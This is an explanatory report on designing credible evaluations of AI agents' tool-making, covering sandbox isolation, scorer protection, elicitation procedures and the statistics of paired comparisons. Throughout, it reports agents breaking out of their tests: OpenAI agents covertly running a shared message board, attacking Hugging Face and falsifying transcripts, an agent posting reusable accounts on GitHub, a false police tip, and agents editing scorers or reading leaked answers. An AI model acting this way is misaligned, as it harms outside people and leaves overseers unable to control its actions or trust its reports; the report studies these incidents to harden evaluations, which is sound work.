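Live access can also make a score unreliable, even when it harms nobody. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents found answers to security challenges in blog posts or browsed to the page hosting the benchmark's dataset. Blocking the pages the evaluator knows about is a weak remedy, because popular benchmarks are copied and discussed all over the web.

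The two main alternatives are package mirrors and simulated services. A package mirror is a local copy of a public software collection, from which the agent can install what it needs. Simulated services are imitations of websites, mail servers or shops that run inside the test.

| Arrangement | What the agent gains | Effect on the score | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live access | Any tool, document or service a user could reach | May include answers that the agent looked up | Real people and systems are within reach |
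| Package mirror | Ready-made code from a fixed collection | Misses the benefit of tools and documents outside the collection | A mirror with its own connection can become a way out |
| Simulated services | Safe copies of things to act on | Misses whatever the evaluator didn't think to build | The agent may confuse copies with the real thing if any live access remains |

The last hazard is easy to underestimate. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. In a case from the October disclosures, a research model had a mock-up of a government form to work on. Either the mock-up didn't load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model then filed the genuine form instead. Both simulations might have been harmless in a sealed environment.

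For most tests of tool-making, a package mirror looks like the best compromise. It supplies the code that agents most often want, and the evaluator can check the log of failed installations, add the packages the agent asked for and rerun the test, which removes failures caused only by a missing package. Live web access makes sense when the test includes use of the web. Even then, the connection should go through a gateway that allows only listed destinations and the kinds of request the task requires, because a permitted website may have a form that the agent could use to send data.

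When an agent has live access, a person or program also needs to watch the run and be able to stop it. AISI's security team caught the July activity through general monitoring of its systems and contained it within about an hour of finding it. Anthropic didn't find the false police tip until 28 September, more than two months after Haiku 4.5 sent it. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a run and will require evaluators to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

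### Agents that share what they find

A package mirror is only as isolated as the systems it runs on. OpenAI had disabled internet access for many of its training and evaluation runs, but gave the agents a package service so they could install software. All the agents used the same service, which had its own internet connection for fetching packages. In May 2026, during training, agents began using it to leave each other messages.

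A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a later outage of the service did not understand what it meant. They rebuilt the service in early July, which accidentally erased the messages. Agents had a new message board running by 8 July, the day OpenAI began a new round of tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets.

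OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the evidence. They estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had intended all the agents to work alone. The counts are approximate because the researchers had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, which they describe as often unreliable.

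The agents at AISI did something similar without a shared service inside the test. One posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Agents with live internet access can use any website that accepts posts as common storage, however well the evaluator has separated their sandboxes.

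Agents can therefore build shared infrastructure that the evaluator never provided, and this undermines the arithmetic of repeated runs. That arithmetic treats each run as a fresh attempt. Suppose that one agent in the till test worked out the file format and left its decoder where the others could find it. A hundred successes might then reflect a single discovery. The success rate would be too high as an estimate of what one agent can do alone, and it would also look more certain than it is. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information:

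effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs in each group that shares something, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs in the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 runs in groups of ten are equivalent to about 18 independent runs. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error rises from 5 percentage points to about 12. If all 100 runs share one service, the effective number is about two. The evaluator also could not estimate ρ well, because there would be no separate group to compare.

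The best protection is to give every run its own copy of every service, with no onward connections, and to destroy the copies afterwards. A shared copy might be acceptable if agents can only read from it, but even read requests can leave traces. The agents at OpenAI could see each other's package installations before they exchanged a message. Evaluators can test for leaks by planting a distinctive string from one sandbox and searching for it from another. They can also compare runs by start time. If later attempts at the same task succeed much more often than earlier ones, information may be passing between runs.

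Unsolvable tasks make all of this more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This doesn't prove that frustration caused the attack, but AISI's misconfigured prompts are further evidence of a link. It takes little effort by comparison to check that a task has a legitimate solution and to give the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck.

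### Keeping the scorer and the records outside

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. OpenAI's version did no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

A score is evidence of an agent's ability only if the agent has to do the task to change the score. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents altered the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of the result. In other cases, agents looked through the project's change history and found a later version of the software they were meant to fix. Evaluators therefore need to keep the scorer where the agent can't change it and the answers where the agent can't read them.

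One option is to run the evaluation software outside the sandbox, as Inspect does. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, explains that the main evaluation process handles the model's tool calls and sends work such as shell commands into the sandbox. The scorer can also stay outside with the expected answers and receive only what the agent submits. AISI warns that agents might one day attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox, so the scorer should treat a submission as data and never run it.

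If the task is to repair a program, the scorer has to run code that the agent has changed. The evaluator can stop all the agent's processes, copy the program into a new sandbox, and run original tests that the agent never had access to. The sandbox should supply only the test inputs. The evaluator can then check the results outside the sandbox, so the agent's code can't read the expected outputs.

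The records need the same protection. Some of the OpenAI agents tried to falsify their transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A log that the agent can edit is little more reliable than the agent's account of what it did. Network logs should come from the gateway, and file snapshots from the host machine. Kirgis and colleagues suggest also logging the scorer's input, marking rules and decision, since the error may be in the scorer.

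### The settings for the till task

Suppose the evaluator of the 200-file test wants to know what a determined user with an ordinary computer could get from the model. The following settings would suit that question.

| Surface | Setting | Enforcement and record |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent may write anything in a working folder; the 200 originals are read-only | The host controls access to the originals, logs writes and copies the folder at the end |
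| Packages | The agent may install from a fixed mirror | Each run has its own mirror, which logs successful and failed requests |
| Processes and sub-agents | Background programs are fine; sub-agents are not | The sandbox has no connection to a model, and the host logs processes and stops them at the end |
| Network | Only the mirror | A gateway outside the sandbox blocks and logs everything else |
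| Memory between runs | None | Each run starts in a new sandbox |
| Accounts | An ordinary user account inside the sandbox | The sandbox contains no outside credentials |
| Scorer | Out of reach | A separate machine holds the expected total and receives one number from the agent |

The program that generated the files also belongs on the scorer's machine, because if the agent found it, the agent could read the format from the code, and perhaps regenerate the sales figures, without decoding anything.

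These settings deliberately give up some realism. A real user might let the agent search the web for the till's manual or start several sub-agents to examine different files. Blocking web access loses little here, because the evaluator invented the file format and the web has no manual for it. If the files came from a real till, somebody might have published a decoder, and web access would turn the task into a search for it. Forbidding memory gives up more realism, and tool libraries need a separate test.

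Before the first run, the evaluator opens a shell in the sandbox and tries to contact an outside address, alter one of the original files and find a string planted from another sandbox. All three attempts should fail, and the gateway's log should include the attempt to contact the outside address. A colleague who hasn't seen the generator then tries to write a decoder with only the tools and packages available to the agent. If the colleague gets stuck because a package is missing, the evaluator can add it to the mirror before testing any model.

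## Bringing out an agent's ability to build tools

If the colleague managed to write a decoder, the sandbox contains everything the till task needs. An agent may still read the files one at a time, run out of tokens and score zero. The model may be unable to work out the format, or it may have worked it out but not thought of saving a script, or assumed that it wasn't allowed to. The score is the same in all three cases, but a user could fix the last two problems with a sentence in the prompt. An evaluator therefore has to decide which failures to help the agent avoid and which to count.

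### Sorting failures

METR's guidelines of March 2024 set out a procedure for bringing out an agent's abilities that remains a reference point. In July 2026 the International Network listed METR's companion protocol among four works that cover agent evaluation in more depth than the Network's own guide.

The evaluator first divides the tasks into a development set, for study and tuning, and a test set, which stays unused until the end. The evaluator then gives the model suitable tools, makes sure it can follow instructions, runs it on the development set, and works out why each failure happened.

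Spurious failures reveal little about the model's ability and are easy to fix in a way that should work on nearly any task. METR's examples include a harness that accidentally cuts off the task instructions and an agent that submits an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. Real failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept or losing track of something read earlier, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs, which include the misread websites, are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may make the agent do worse on another.

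The evaluator improves the prompts, tools or training, runs the development set again and repeats the process. This stage ends when no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure, or has dealt with the five biggest causes and finds that new ones keep appearing. The evaluator then runs the test set. Real failures now stand, even if reading them gives the evaluator an idea for a better prompt. When a failure is spurious, the evaluator can still repair the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. This is fair because the aim is to estimate what moderate further work would achieve without doing all of it first.

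METR's *Resources* page warns that mistakes in sorting real failures from spurious ones can push the estimate either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts the till task 20 times. It succeeds eight times, fails six times because a package is missing and fails six times because it misreads the format. Counting all 12 failures gives a success rate of 40%. Counting the six package failures as successes gives 70%. But if the evaluator installs the package and reruns those six attempts, perhaps three succeed and three fail because the agent misreads the format, which gives 55%. A spurious failure can hide a real one, so rerunning the attempt is safer than counting it as a success.

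Failures to build tools are unusually hard to classify. METR counts it as a trade-off when an agent does arithmetic "mentally" that code could do, or writes a large block of code in one go without testing it. This makes sense because an agent that always builds a tool will waste effort on short jobs. However, METR counts a failure as spurious when the agent uses only a few of its available tools and they suit the task badly. An agent that has a shell but decodes 200 files by hand could fit either description.

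METR lets the evaluator either fix trade-offs at test time or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set and count any that remain as failures. The evaluator should choose before seeing any test results, and can base the choice on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A determined user who saw the agent decoding files by hand would tell it to write a script, so a test of what that user could do should treat the failure as fixable, while a test of the product as sold should count it.

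### What a repaired environment adds

Missing software is the clearest cause of spurious failures in an open toolset. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's runs on InterCode, a set of beginner-level capture-the-flag challenges. Docent, made by the research lab Transluce, uses language models to search and group transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents did. With it, they found that GPT-4o often called programs that weren't installed. After repairs, its success rate on 79 tasks, with five runs each, rose from 68.6% to 78%. This is a gain of 9.4 percentage points, which the write-up rounds to 10%, and a relative improvement of about 14%.

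The 9.4-point increase measures the combined effect of all the repairs, so the share due to Python packages is unknown. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* attributes the increase to "simply adding those packages", but according to the full write-up, six of the fourteen additions were Python packages and the other eight were Linux programs, such as `exiftool` and `binwalk`. The researchers also switched on network access, and at least one task had been failing because the agent couldn't download a file.

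Network access can also let agents look up the answers, as CAISI found on Cybench, a harder set of challenges. To measure how much the packages helped, an evaluator should install them first, rerun the tasks, and allow network access only in a separate condition.

Removing faulty tasks can have a larger effect than repairing the environment. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. Leaving those tasks out raised the average share of tasks that an agent would solve five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. If the first average covers all 50 tasks, agents scored only about 1.6% on the excluded half, and dropping any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass would have nearly doubled the average. The increase is therefore meaningful only if the excluded tasks really were faulty. Kirgis and colleagues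 had language models flag tasks without seeing the scores and then checked each flagged task by hand, which makes the classification more believable.

METR ran into the same problem in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Dropping seven problematic tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because METR had looked for faults only in failed runs. Dropping the tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

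### How METR and AISI elicit now

METR has recently used a shorter version of the 2024 procedure. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examines whether models perform worse in METR's general harnesses than in the developers' products. In one of these harnesses, ReAct, the agent acts, sees the result and acts again in a simple loop. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

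METR added messages telling the agent how many tokens remained and made the software retry requests that timed out. It then looked for tasks on which a product harness did much worse than METR's own and read the transcripts from those tasks for technical faults. In some runs, the scorer had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex had a clear advantage over the general harness it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, changing the harness could change scores by dozens of points. METR's agents kept their memory and their ability to run code in every harness, however, so the result supports only the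 narrower claim that a polished coding product adds little to a decent general harness on these tasks.

Outside evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR relied on this statement without verifying it.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, puts more emphasis on experimental design. It recommends establishing a baseline, running a pilot, preventing leaks between tuning and test data, and recording techniques that didn't work. Its checks include fixing egregious failures and making sure the agent uses external tools properly. AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different skills and computing budgets. For tool-making, a novice might give the agent a shell and a vague request,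 while an expert might show it how to organise a library of scripts, so testing one case can't replace testing the other.

### Steps for tool-making

These procedures cover agents in general. Adapted to tool-making, they suggest six steps, which the evaluator should try out on development tasks:

1. Confirm that the agent can write, run and save files. Have it save a short script and call it several steps later. Check what else survives between steps, too. On one InterCode task, GPT-4o repeatedly wrote code that relied on variables from earlier steps, although the prompt warned that they would be gone.
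2. Say that building tools is allowed. One sentence is enough: "You may write scripts, save them in this folder and use them again." METR counts waiting for approval from a user who isn't there as a spurious failure. GPT-5 in Codex still showed some of this confusion, ending many runs with a report that offered further help.
3. Show one example of the whole cycle, in which an agent notices repeated work, writes a script, tests it on a case with a known answer, saves it and calls it again. The example should come from an unrelated job. For the till task, a script that renames photographs by date would do.
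4. Ask after each step whether a tool would help, and make it clear that "no" is an acceptable answer. The question has a cost. If asking and answering take 300 tokens (an invented figure), doing so 100 times uses 30,000, so it may be better to ask every ten steps.
5. Give the agent enough tokens, time and memory for a tool to repay the cost of building it.
6. Read the transcripts for tools that the agent abandoned or never used, and fix whatever got in the way.

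The prompts in steps 2 to 4 are best added one at a time. If permission alone gets the agent to build useful tools, the example and the repeated question make the evaluation more expensive and the result harder to interpret. If none of the three makes a difference, the evaluator has somewhat better evidence that the problem lies with the model.

### When a tool repays its cost

Suppose a tool costs 40,000 tokens to build, including debugging, and saves 2,000 tokens each time the agent uses it. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example. The number of uses needed to recover the cost is

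break-even uses = building cost ÷ saving per use = 40,000 ÷ 2,000 = 20

If processing one record takes 3,000 tokens by hand and 1,000 with the tool, the budget determines which approach looks better.

| Token budget | Records finished by hand | Records finished after building the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 60 |
| 500,000 | 166 | 460 |

With a budget of 30,000 tokens, an agent that starts by building the tool runs out before it finishes a single record. A sensible agent would work by hand, and its transcript would look the same as that of an agent that couldn't build the tool. A task with only ten records also hides the ability, however large the budget. If an agent builds no tools, an evaluator can't infer much about its ability to build them unless the task offered well over 20 chances to use one.

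Twenty uses may also be too few. If only half of the agent's attempts produce a working tool, and each attempt takes the full 40,000 tokens, the expected saving per use falls to 1,000 tokens and the break-even point rises to 40 uses. Memory between tasks also matters. If the agent uses the tool eight times per task and the evaluator clears the sandbox after each one, building the tool always uses more tokens than it saves. If saved scripts survive, a working tool breaks even during the third task.

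The calculation leaves out tools that do something the model couldn't do by hand, such as searching thousands of moves in a simulated game. A tool like that can be worth building even for a single use.

The right size for the budget is less clear. METR's companion protocol of 2024 recommends spending at least twice as much on computing as a person's labour on the task would cost. If the task would take a person three hours at, say, $50 an hour, the budget would be at least $300. This rule gives longer tasks larger budgets. A fixed cap restricts long tasks most, and those are often the ones with enough repeated work to justify building a tool.

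Recent token budgets vary widely. In METR's comparison of harnesses, Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 32 million, partly because OpenAI's newer interface made METR's harness use more tokens per action, but METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. AISI used 2.5 million for its measurements of cyber time horizons, published in May 2026. Even with that limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded on the longest tasks in the suite.

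Other AISI work found that token budgets matter more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues then tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, that newer models gained the most, and that models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that raising the token budget changes how fast AI appears to be progressing.

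METR's modest gains beyond 5 million tokens don't contradict this, since the tasks and models differ, but they mean that no single number will suit every evaluation. In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is fine if it barely changes with spending, but that a score that keeps rising needs a metric that accounts for spending.

One way to check whether an agent had enough tokens is to plot its score at each level of token use, counting every run still unfinished at that point as a failure. When METR did this for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the curve hadn't clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million and found that the time horizon barely changed.

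The second measurement is essential for tool-making. The curve from the first shows how an agent used its tokens when told it had 8 million. An agent told it has 32 million may decide at the start to build something that would take too many tokens under the smaller budget. The evaluator therefore needs to tell the agent its budget in each run and show it how much remains.

### Reading what the agent did with its tools

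AISI points out that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why, and that trouble with external tools may not reflect a limit on the model's capability. Reading transcripts can reveal the reason, but there may be too many to read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 transcripts of runs by nine models, many of them more than 10,000 words long.

Some of the work needs no judgement. If the host machine logs when the agent writes and runs files, a short program can list every saved script and count how often the agent called it. The evaluator can then concentrate on scripts the agent never called or suddenly stopped calling, and on pairs of near-identical scripts.

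A language model can help identify the reasons. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a two-stage method that asks the same question about every transcript and then groups the answers by cause. Its example question is whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. For tool-making, a suitable question would be "Did the agent stop using a script it had saved, and what happened just before?" Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives, so a person has to check them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the automatic labels with human ones on transcripts that weren't used to write the marking instructions.

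The next table applies METR's categories to some likely findings. The classifications are judgements, and a different question could change them.

| What the transcript shows | Likely category | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A saved script crashes because a package is missing | Spurious | Install the package and rerun |
| The harness drops old messages, and the agent rewrites a script it already has | Trade-off | On development tasks, try listing the saved scripts in the prompt |
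| The agent drops a working script after one confusing error | Trade-off | On development tasks, try a general reminder to read errors and retry |
| The agent builds an elaborate tool for a job it has to do twice | Trade-off, perhaps caused by the encouragement | Soften the prompt on development tasks |
| The script rests on a wrong theory of the file format, and the agent never notices | Real | Try to improve it on development tasks; leave it standing in the test |

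An agent may have good reason to leave a tool unused. It may have found a quicker method, or too little work may have remained to justify finishing the tool. Using a tool can also be a mistake. On one of METR's tasks, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a script that used up most of the queries without printing the results, so the agent got no information from them. Counting scripts would have made these runs look like successful tool-making.

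### Helping too much

Elicitation can also inflate a model's score, most obviously when a hint contains part of the solution. After repairing InterCode, Meng and colleagues still had 11 tasks that GPT-4o had failed in all five runs. Four of these tasks were broken. The researchers got the agent through five of the other seven by intervening, which was a good way to learn how close it had come to solving them. Some of these interventions would be hard to defend as a way of raising a score. For one task, the researchers searched online, learned that the answer was in the unused disk space near a suspicious file, and hinted to the agent that it might be there.

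METR has a useful test for such cases. A failure is spurious if a single piece of text, added to the prompt for every task, would supply the missing knowledge, and real if the agent needs a fact about one particular task. An agent that only needed to be told "Saved files remain available, but variables do not" or "You may write scripts" has therefore failed spuriously, while one that needed to be told that the till files store amounts in cents has really failed. "Consider different encodings", a hint that let GPT-4o solve another InterCode task, is a borderline case. It is sensible advice for many puzzles, but the researchers thought of it after seeing which mistake the agent had made.

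Tuning on the test tasks is less obvious because each change can look reasonable on its own. An evaluator reads the failed test runs, improves the wording about tools and runs the test again. After several rounds, the test set has become a second development set. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign, and suggests also trying an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks. Comparing the two scores only works if the test set wasn't used for tuning.

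Choosing the best of several prompts or harnesses by their test scores also inflates the result, because the winner's score usually reflects luck as well as ability. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an extreme example. To see how long a time horizon its tasks could measure, METR constructed an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warned that the 10-hour figure was strongly biased upwards, because the best agent for each task was picked after seeing the results. Evaluators should choose a prompt or harness using development tasks and then run only that one on the test set. The same applies when software searches for better harnesses automatically.

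Encouragement can also lower a score. A weak model may follow an instruction to build tools, use up its budget on code that doesn't work, and do worse than it would have without them. The next section gives a measured case. Strong models may also need different scaffolds. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in the more elaborate Triframe. The evaluator should therefore also run the plain shell on the development set, and keep the encouragement only for models that benefit from it.

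Reading only the failed runs also biases scores upward, because nobody looks for undeserved successes. Meng and colleagues found one on Cybench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a challenge by reading the answer in a setup file left in the sandbox by mistake. With the answer removed, it failed all ten attempts. When successes are corrected too, a developer who wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may be tempted to discount valid ones. METR therefore recommends altering and rerunning a task only if there is a clear bug or if people also find it significantly easier than the original human testers did.

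METR also suggests testing the elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works, the model should score about the same with and without the password. An evaluator could adapt this by training a model to avoid writing reusable scripts unless it sees the password, then checking whether the six steps restore the behaviour without it. If they don't, a low tool-making score from another model isn't strong evidence that it lacks the ability.

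An easier check is to give the task to a second team. METR considers elicitation adequate if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the test score. On the till task, the second team might get a week with the development tasks and the same model, then one attempt at the test set. If it adds 30 points by changing two lines of the prompt, the first team stopped too early.

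## Comparing the same model with and without tool-making

To find out whether an agent's tools help, the evaluator runs the same model with and without tool-making, keeping the tasks, budget and scorer the same, and compares the results task by task. A higher score after elicitation doesn't show that the tools helped, because the new prompt may have improved the agent's work in other ways, or the later runs may have been luckier.

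### What to hold constant and what to vary

Keeping everything but the tools the same takes some care. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) gave coding agents three sets of tools for the same tasks. They started every run from a fresh copy of the files, erased the project's change history, restored the original test files before scoring, and ran every combination three times.

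Both conditions need the same limit on tokens or money, and whatever the tool-making agent uses to build its tools has to count toward that limit. Alternating the two conditions over the same few days also helps, since a provider may change a model or its interface without much notice.

Defining "without tool-making" is harder, because an agent with a shell can always write a script. The term is used for at least three comparisons, which measure different things.

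| Conditions compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| A fixed toolset and a shell | The value of running code at all, whether or not the agent saves it |
| A shell that loses its saved scripts after every step and an ordinary shell | The value of keeping scripts during a task |
| An ordinary shell and a shell with encouragement to build tools | The value of the encouragement |

The Duke group's experiment on ARC-AGI-3, which cleared the agent's workspace after every call, was of the second kind. In some systems, tool-making is harder to remove on its own. *OpenSage* (2026) describes an agent that builds new tools on top of a supplied toolkit. To test the tools' contribution on 300 cybersecurity tasks, its developers replaced both the toolkit and the software that manages self-made tools with a raw terminal, because the toolkit would have been unusable without that software. The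 resulting difference combines the value of the developers' tools with the value of the agent's own.

### Live-SWE-agent

The best-known comparison of this sort is of the third kind. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether a coding agent does better when its prompt keeps suggesting that it build tools. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code and has to fix the bug, and hidden tests then check the fix.

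Xia and colleagues started with mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is Bash. They kept its control loop and its limits of 250 steps and $3 per task, and changed only the text that the model reads. They added instructions to the opening prompt on how to write a tool in Python, with an example. They told the agent to make at least a simple editing tool and that its tools didn't have to be general. After each step, they prompted the agent to reflect on its work so far and decide whether a new tool would help.

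The agent starts each task without any self-made tools. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the agent therefore reuses its tools mainly in later steps of the same task.

All four models that Xia and colleagues ran on the full benchmark scored higher with the encouragement. The dollar figures are average costs per task.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain in points |
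|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8%, $0.04 | 63.0%, $0.05 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0%, $0.28 | 68.4%, $0.27 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6%, $0.56 | 75.4%, $0.68 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2%, $0.46 | 77.4%, $0.48 | 3.2 |

Sonnet 4.5 also rose from 40% to 46% on 50 tasks in other programming languages, a difference of three tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 public tasks, it scored 45.8% with tool-making and 43.6% in SWE-agent. SWE-agent is a different harness, with nearly 7,000 lines of code and its own hand-made tools, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of tool-making.

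Many of the tools were conveniences. One search script takes a pattern and a directory, skips folders that rarely matter, shows the lines around each match and stops after 20 matches. Bash can do this in a single long command, but the agent has to get the options right every time, and a careless search can fill the model's context with results. The agent's own editor prints a warning when the text to be replaced isn't in the file, whereas `sed` changes nothing and still reports success, so the agent may treat the bug as fixed.

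The agent wrote a more specialised tool for a task in Open Library, a project that catalogues books. Some of the project's test files were in the binary form of MARC, a format libraries use to exchange records. The tool, `marc_analyzer.py`, printed these files in readable form, including the language fields that the bug concerned. It looks a lot like the decoder in the till task, but it was easier to write because it imports the project's own MARC reader, so the agent didn't have to work out the format.

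Xia and colleagues say that simple Bash commands couldn't easily have done this. That is fair, but the agent that wasn't encouraged to make tools could run Python from the same shell and might have written much the same program. Xia and colleagues also describe a script for analysing Go code, and credit it with solving a task that the best earlier agent had failed. Each agent made only one attempt, so we can't know whether the script explains the different results.

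### Encouragement and permission

Both versions of the agent had a shell, so both could make tools. The 4.8-point gain for Sonnet 4.5 therefore measures the effect of encouraging the agent to make tools. The comparison didn't test how much worse an agent would do if it couldn't make them, and that difference could be much larger. The prompts for both versions also included advice to write a script to reproduce the bug, so the unencouraged agent very probably wrote scripts that were left out of its reported count of 0.00 tools per task.

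Xia and colleagues tried to separate the effects of their two changes on 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Sonnet 4.5.

| Version | Tasks solved | Tools per task |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement | 62% | 0.00 |
| Instructions in the opening prompt | 64% | 2.92 |
| Instructions and a reminder after each step | 76% | 3.28 |

They conclude that the reminders are necessary to get useful tools. But the number of tasks solved didn't rise in proportion to the number of tools. When the average went from no counted tools to nearly three per task, the agent solved one more task out of 50, but when it rose by another third of a tool per task, the agent solved six more. Perhaps the reminders led to better tools, or to tools at better moments. But a message that tells an agent to stop and think about its work might help even if the agent never builds anything. The published experiments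 don't include the obvious control, a reminder of the same length that asks the agent to review its progress and doesn't mention tools.

One model, GPT-5-Nano, did much worse when encouraged to make tools, falling from 44% to 14% on the same 50 tasks. Its transcripts showed that it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Testing only the encouraged version would have underestimated the share of bugs it could fix by about two-thirds.

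With tool-making, GPT-5-mini fell from 60% to 58% on these tasks, GPT-5 rose from 60% to 68%, and two older Claude models gained four and six points. Xia and colleagues infer that stronger models benefit more. GPT-5-Nano's results are good evidence that tool-making hurts very weak models, but the rest of the pattern is much less clear on the full benchmark, where GPT-5-mini gained 3.2 points, the same as Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the four models tested.

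### How much could be chance

The simplest calculation treats the two conditions as separate samples. If they solve shares *p* and *q* of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n]

The rise from 62% to 76% on 50 tasks is 14 points, plus or minus about 18, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The rise from 70.6% to 75.4% on 500 tasks is 4.8 points, plus or minus about 5.5, which doesn't rule out zero either. GPT-5-Nano's fall of 30 points has a margin of about 17, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

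This calculation throws away useful information. Both conditions attempted the same tasks, and some tasks are hard for any agent, so the two sets of results tend to rise and fall together. A paired analysis scores each task +1 if only the tool-making agent solved it, −1 if only the other agent did, and 0 if the two agreed. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula, which takes the average of these differences and divides their standard deviation by √*n* to get the standard error. If the encouragement gains *g* tasks and loses *l*, that works out as

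difference = (g − l) / n

margin = 1.96 × √[((g + l)/n − difference²) / n]

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing wherever practicable, since it usually makes the estimate more precise at no extra cost.

For Sonnet 4.5 on the full benchmark, *g* − *l* is 24 tasks. The paper gives only the totals, so the next table uses invented splits that all produce the same gain.

| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Gain and margin in points |
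|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 4.8 ± 1.9 |
| 50 | 26 | 4.8 ± 3.4 |
| 68 | 44 | 4.8 ± 4.1 |
| 111 | 87 | 4.8 ± 5.5 |

The last row shows what to expect if results under the two conditions were independent, and its margin matches the unpaired one. With 50 tasks gained and 26 lost, the interval runs from 1.4 to 8.2 points, so the encouragement would have had some effect, though possibly a small one.

Other research gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that an agent's score had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs of the benchmark, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. On 500 tasks, 1.5 points is 7.5 tasks. If repeated runs are independent, two runs of an identical agent would disagree on about 2 × 7.5², or 112, tasks. That matches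 the third row, so the second may be optimistic. Yang and colleagues found somewhat steadier agents. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, nine runs with three different toolsets all gave the same result on 74 tasks for one agent and 79 for the other.

The 4.8-point gain is therefore probably slightly more than luck would explain. All four models improved, which makes a real effect more likely. Their average gain is 3.7 points, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points if the four comparisons are independent.

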